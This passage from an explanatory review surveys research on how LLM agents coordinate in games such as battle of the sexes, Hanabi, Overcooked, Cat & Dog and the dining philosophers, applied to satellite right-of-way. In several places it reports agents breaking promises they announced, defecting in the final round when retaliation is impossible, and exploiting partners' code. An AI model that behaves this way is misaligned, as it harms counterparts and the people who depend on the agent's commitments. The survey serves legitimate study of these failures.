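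Some letters won much more often than others, and the favorites differed between models, even when single agents had shown no preference at the start. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) followed up with larger groups. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the result was that above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That makes one developer's agents more predictable. But if the favored word depends on the model, two large populations from different developers could each be consistent and still disagree whenever they met.

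Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognize the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models they questioned all gave answers that assumed a single partner. An agent that stuck to its first successful letter, the textbook answer for two players, would prevent the group from agreeing. The reply is convincing about the group's behavior, but the habit of repeating whatever just worked may still come from training data, as the researchers accept.

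The researchers also tested how stable a convention is by adding agents that always used a different letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% figure came from groups of 48 Llama 3 agents, where one such agent was enough. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned an unfavored letter even when no such agents were added.

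This finding is a reason to doubt that a right-of-way convention will last once it emerges. However, it comes from groups in which every agent used the same model. *Indirect tipping* (2026), which studied the same effect with four newer open-weight models, also used single-model groups. Flint Ashery and colleagues list groups that mix models as future work.

### When copies must do different things

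A right-of-way problem is harder for copies of a model than agreeing on a letter, because the copies have to act differently. Researchers often study a milder version called battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly tend to take turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did badly with a partner that took turns. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found large differences between models in the same game. By the last round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

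In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in one-round games without messages. They told each model that the other player was running the same model. A pair scored 0 if it did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, +1 for the best possible joint result and −1 for the worst. With the satellite payoffs used earlier, the two operators together would expect to lose about $34,700 per conjunction at a score of 0, $1,000 at +1 and about $67,300 at −0.5.

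The game closest to the satellite problem is anti-coordination, in which both players gain only by choosing differently. Several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in this game, although they did well in games that reward matching. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies of a model with the same information tend to reason their way to the same choice. The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, kept strongly positive scores. The results don't show how much of this difference comes from the models' ability and how much from the way their providers run them.

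Telling a model that it faces something similar to itself can also make it more likely to yield. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most models playing chicken swerved about 90% of the time at first. When the researchers gave them a score for how similar the other player was, they swerved more often, usually every time. Both sides swerving works for drivers, but in the satellite game, both sides moving is worse than both choosing at random.

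Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, used a classic computer science problem to study agents that compete for shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone grabs the left fork first, nobody can eat. When five copies of the same model acted at once and couldn't talk, they got stuck in 25% of games with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random got stuck in only 13%, because they are less likely to all reach for the same side than copies that reason alike.

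The researchers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the conditions:

| Condition | Games that got stuck |
|---|---|
| No messages, no rule | 90% |
| One round of messages before acting | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents reach right first, odd-numbered agents left | 0% |

Each zero comes from 20 games, so the true rate in each case could be as high as about 16%, but the difference is still far too large to be chance. The numbering rule works like a satellite tie-breaker and needs no messages.

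One round of messages probably failed because all five agents announced their plans at the same moment and then had to act, with no chance to change plans that clashed. Airliners' collision-avoidance units can manage with a single announcement, but they have rules about whose announcement counts, and the agents at the table had no such rules.

### Why two good conventions can fail together

Researchers had noticed a similar problem before language models played these games. In 2020, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reported on agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. Agents trained with a method called SAD played well with their training partners but failed with other agents trained by the same method, because each pair had invented its own meanings for the hints.

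The problem is now called zero-shot coordination. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) defines it as a test in which developers agree on a general learning rule, train their agents separately and then pair them for the first time.

A game called Cat & Dog shows why good agents can fail to coordinate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Together they gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off, which uses no points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal.

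"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are both perfect conventions, and two agents that share either one always earn 10 points. If Alice follows one and Bob the other, they always lose 10. Let *r* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. Signaling beats the guaranteed 5 points from removing the wall only if

$$10r - 10(1-r) > 5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > 75\%$$

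When unfamiliar agents meet, *r* is about 50% and the light gives no benefit on average. Each agent's convention works perfectly on its own, and testing the agent with copies of itself would never reveal the danger.

Hayler and colleagues had language models from different developers play this game, and most pairs scored well below 5. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that turning the light on was the first option and so stood for the cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took a lit bulb as a warning and guessed dog. Each model described its reading as the usual or natural one. Agents that wrote code often sorted the options alphabetically, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Two agents could therefore get opposite answers by applying the same alphabetical rule in different languages, much as two satellite operators can by applying the same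 mass rule to different databases.

Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy of removing the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time, but only 5% after the researchers told it its partner was a copy of itself.

Other-play is meant to solve this during training by stopping agents from relying on differences that don't matter, such as which of two equivalent signals means what. Chirra and colleagues point out in a separate 2026 paper that someone has to identify those interchangeable features in advance. Other-play also can't create a right-of-way rule, because "the lower catalog number moves" and "the higher catalog number moves" work equally well, and an agent trained to avoid arbitrary choices has no reason to pick either.

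Studies usually test such methods on several agents trained with the same code but different random starting points. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether this test is too easy by pairing agents from different implementations of the same method. These pairs more closely resemble two companies that follow one published standard.

Separately trained agents don't always clash. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. But all five runs used the same training method, and the lanes and road layout probably reduced the number of arbitrary choices the agents had to make.

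### Newer agents from different developers

The best evidence that capable agents can overcome the problem comes from Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues' *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026). They gave each model up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game, test it against itself and improve it. They asked for a program that would work with partner programs written by someone else. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

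The table shows average scores when a program played with itself and when it played with a program from a separate run. Overcooked V2 is a game about two cooks sharing a kitchen, and Yokai is a cooperative card game that tests memory.

| Game | Other-play: itself / separate run | GPT-6 Astra: itself / separate run | Claude Fable 5.1: itself / separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, simple kitchen | 149 / 47 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
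| Overcooked V2, wide kitchen where cooks form a convention as they play | 175 / −11 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 6.6 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |

These scores compare runs of one model, but the researchers also paired programs from different models. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, the mixed pairs beat the best score that earlier methods had reached with separate runs. The best mixed pair combined programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Those programs included code for taking complementary roles and for detecting when a partner had departed from a convention.

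The two 2026 papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Hayler and colleagues mostly tested older models, which had to act or write their code in one attempt. They also found no steady improvement with newer models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in Cat & Dog far less often than GPT-5.2 did. But GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Overcooked V2 when it had two hours to test its program. Preparation time therefore seems to matter as well as the model, and satellite operators have time to test their software before launch.

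The goal developers set also matters. When Chirra and colleagues told the models only to maximize their programs' scores with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with programs from other runs grew. A company that tests its agents only against its own fleet could make them worse at dealing with other companies' agents while its test results improve.

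### What a written rulebook adds

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether agents can follow a convention they read about. Human Hanabi players have published a set of conventions for giving hints, and a hobbyist program called Will-Hanabi follows them. Two copies of that program score 21.1 points together.

| Model | With Will-Hanabi, no rulebook | With Will-Hanabi, rulebook provided | With bots trained on human games, no rulebook | With those bots, rulebook provided |
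|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.4 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.1 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 |

When agents from two developers followed the same written rulebook, they worked together almost as well as copies of the same agent did, even though the developers shared no code and didn't train the agents together. This is encouraging for a published right-of-way standard. But the rulebook made little difference when the partners were bots trained on human games, and two of the four models scored slightly lower with it, so the benefit depends on the partner following the same rulebook.

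A rulebook can also give general advice instead of specific conventions. Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction telling agents to avoid plans that depend on an arbitrary signal or division of roles. In Cat & Dog, models from different developers then consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. When the agents were copies of the same model, the instruction reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious in tasks where they could have worked out a convention as they went.

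General advice of this kind is not enough to settle right-of-way problems. In the tunnel, one agent has to go first, and any choice between two identical agents is arbitrary. Developers can use the advice to warn an agent not to assume that its own preference is obvious, but they still need to agree on a rule that assigns the roles.

### When the agents' interests differ

In Overcooked, Hanabi and Cat & Dog, both players receive the same score, so neither gains by making the other do the work. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies agents with partly opposed interests. Two agents share a limited supply of materials, and each needs some of them for private projects. Each can send up to five messages before they decide separately what to buy. If their orders together exceed the supply, both get nothing.

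The researchers paired each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, with itself and with the others in 720 four-round games. The table shows the results for the games with the most conflict.

| Pair | Rounds in which orders exceeded supply | Rounds with the best joint result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 27.5% |
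| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Every mixed pair clashed less often than either of its models did when paired with a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help when goals conflict, which fits the finding that copies tend to make the same choice. But no mixed pair reached the best division as often as the better of its two models did with a copy. Avoiding a clash matters more in orbit than perfect efficiency, so these results are mildly reassuring. But they come from three models that were not the strongest of their time, and the agents could talk before acting.

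How often a model cooperates also varies by developer. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Coordination scores were similar across models, between 0.62 and 0.85. In games where each player can gain at the other's expense, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

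Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. A software update could therefore stop an agent from yielding when another company's agent relies on it to do so. Other satellite operators face a similar risk because they depend on a maneuver threshold that SpaceX can change by itself. The experiments provide limited evidence about particular pairs of models. Sixteen of the cheaper models played against each other, five times per combination, while the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition.

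One uncooperative partner can change how a cooperative model behaves. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models of different sizes in the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves. When one of them played the smallest model, which usually betrayed its partner, both ended up betraying each other. In battle of the sexes, pairs that included the smallest model also stopped taking turns.

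### Promises and punishment

Talking helps agents with conflicting goals, but less reliably than a binding commitment would. In the most competitive games run by Yao and colleagues, copies of a model stayed within the supply in 22% of rounds without messages and 70% with them. However, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but worsened it in battle of the sexes, where players have to settle whose preference wins.

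Agents don't always do what they announce, either. In the fork experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents took the action they had announced only 76% of the time, even in the version with three rounds of messages, where they never got stuck. Yao and colleagues also saw agents lose track of earlier agreements as a conversation went on.

A promise kept 76% of the time would have only limited value in orbit. If operator A announced that it would move, and such announcements were kept at that rate, operator B would do better to hold. With the earlier satellite payoffs, holding would cost B about $12,000 on average, and moving would cost about $20,000. If A always kept its word, holding would cost B nothing. Ordinary software can reliably carry out a logged promise to move, so satellite operators have little reason to leave that step to a language model.

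The prospect of punishment keeps some models cooperative. Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten, but never in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Satellite operators meet repeatedly and don't know which conjunction will be their last, which should help keep partners like Gemini 3 Pro cooperative. Small operators that seldom meet the same fleet twice are less protected.

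*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2026 benchmark that tested language models with repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts. In that benchmark, models with stronger reasoning betrayed their partners more readily when they met only once. Greater ability may therefore help agents find a compatible plan when they share a goal, as it did in Overcooked, without making them more willing to accept the disadvantage of yielding.

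### Agents that read each other's programs

Program equilibrium could help agents that meet only once, since each can check the other's program before acting. People tried it in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, well before language models could write usable code. Entrants submitted programs that received each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that analyzing an opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A follow-up tournament in 2014 instead let each program safely simulate its opponent.

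Language models can read code that wasn't written to a fixed pattern, which removes part of this difficulty. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had models write programs for such games after seeing their opponents' programs. The models built tools to analyze that code and adapted their strategies to what they found. This is more practical than Tennenholtz's test for identical text, but a model can use it to exploit a partner as well as to cooperate. For example, if a satellite's program detects that another satellite will always move, its own satellite can stay on course.

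In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the players write conditional rules that both can see, and a neutral program carries them out. A rule can detect similar conditions in the other player's rule, so the two can cooperate without being identical. For satellites, both operators would have to trust whoever ran the program. The program would need the power to send commands to both spacecraft, or at least to record which operator had broken its rule.

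### What agent protocols specify

Companies already have common standards for connecting their agents, such as Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents that may come from different vendors. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists its main goals as letting agents discover each other's capabilities, agree on a format such as text or files, manage shared tasks and exchange information securely. Those goals do not include deciding which agent goes first when two try to use the same resource.

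The standard mainly suits agents that already have different roles. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a manager's agent asks a supplier's agent for an ingredient, and the supplier's agent can suggest a substitute if the ingredient is unavailable. Neither has to give way, because one agent asks and the other provides. If two buyers' agents wanted the supplier's last crate, the supplier could choose between them, but two satellites have no equivalent party to decide which one gives way.

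A2A also lets agents work together without access to each other's internal workings. Companies want this to protect their trade secrets, but it means agents cannot use the protocol alone to check what another agent's program would do. They have to rely on messages, reputation and any rules their developers have agreed on elsewhere.

Network engineers have started to address conflicts between agents more directly. AI agents increasingly manage telephone and computer networks, and two of them may try to change the same equipment. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) explains where such conflicts come from and how to resolve them. It is a first draft, dated June 2026, and is meant to be informational, so it would not set a binding standard even if the engineers approved it.

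Developers could use A2A to send a message like the "claimed" status on the Starling hub. They would first have to agree on what the claim commits an agent to do, how long it lasts, and which agent yields if both send one at the same time.
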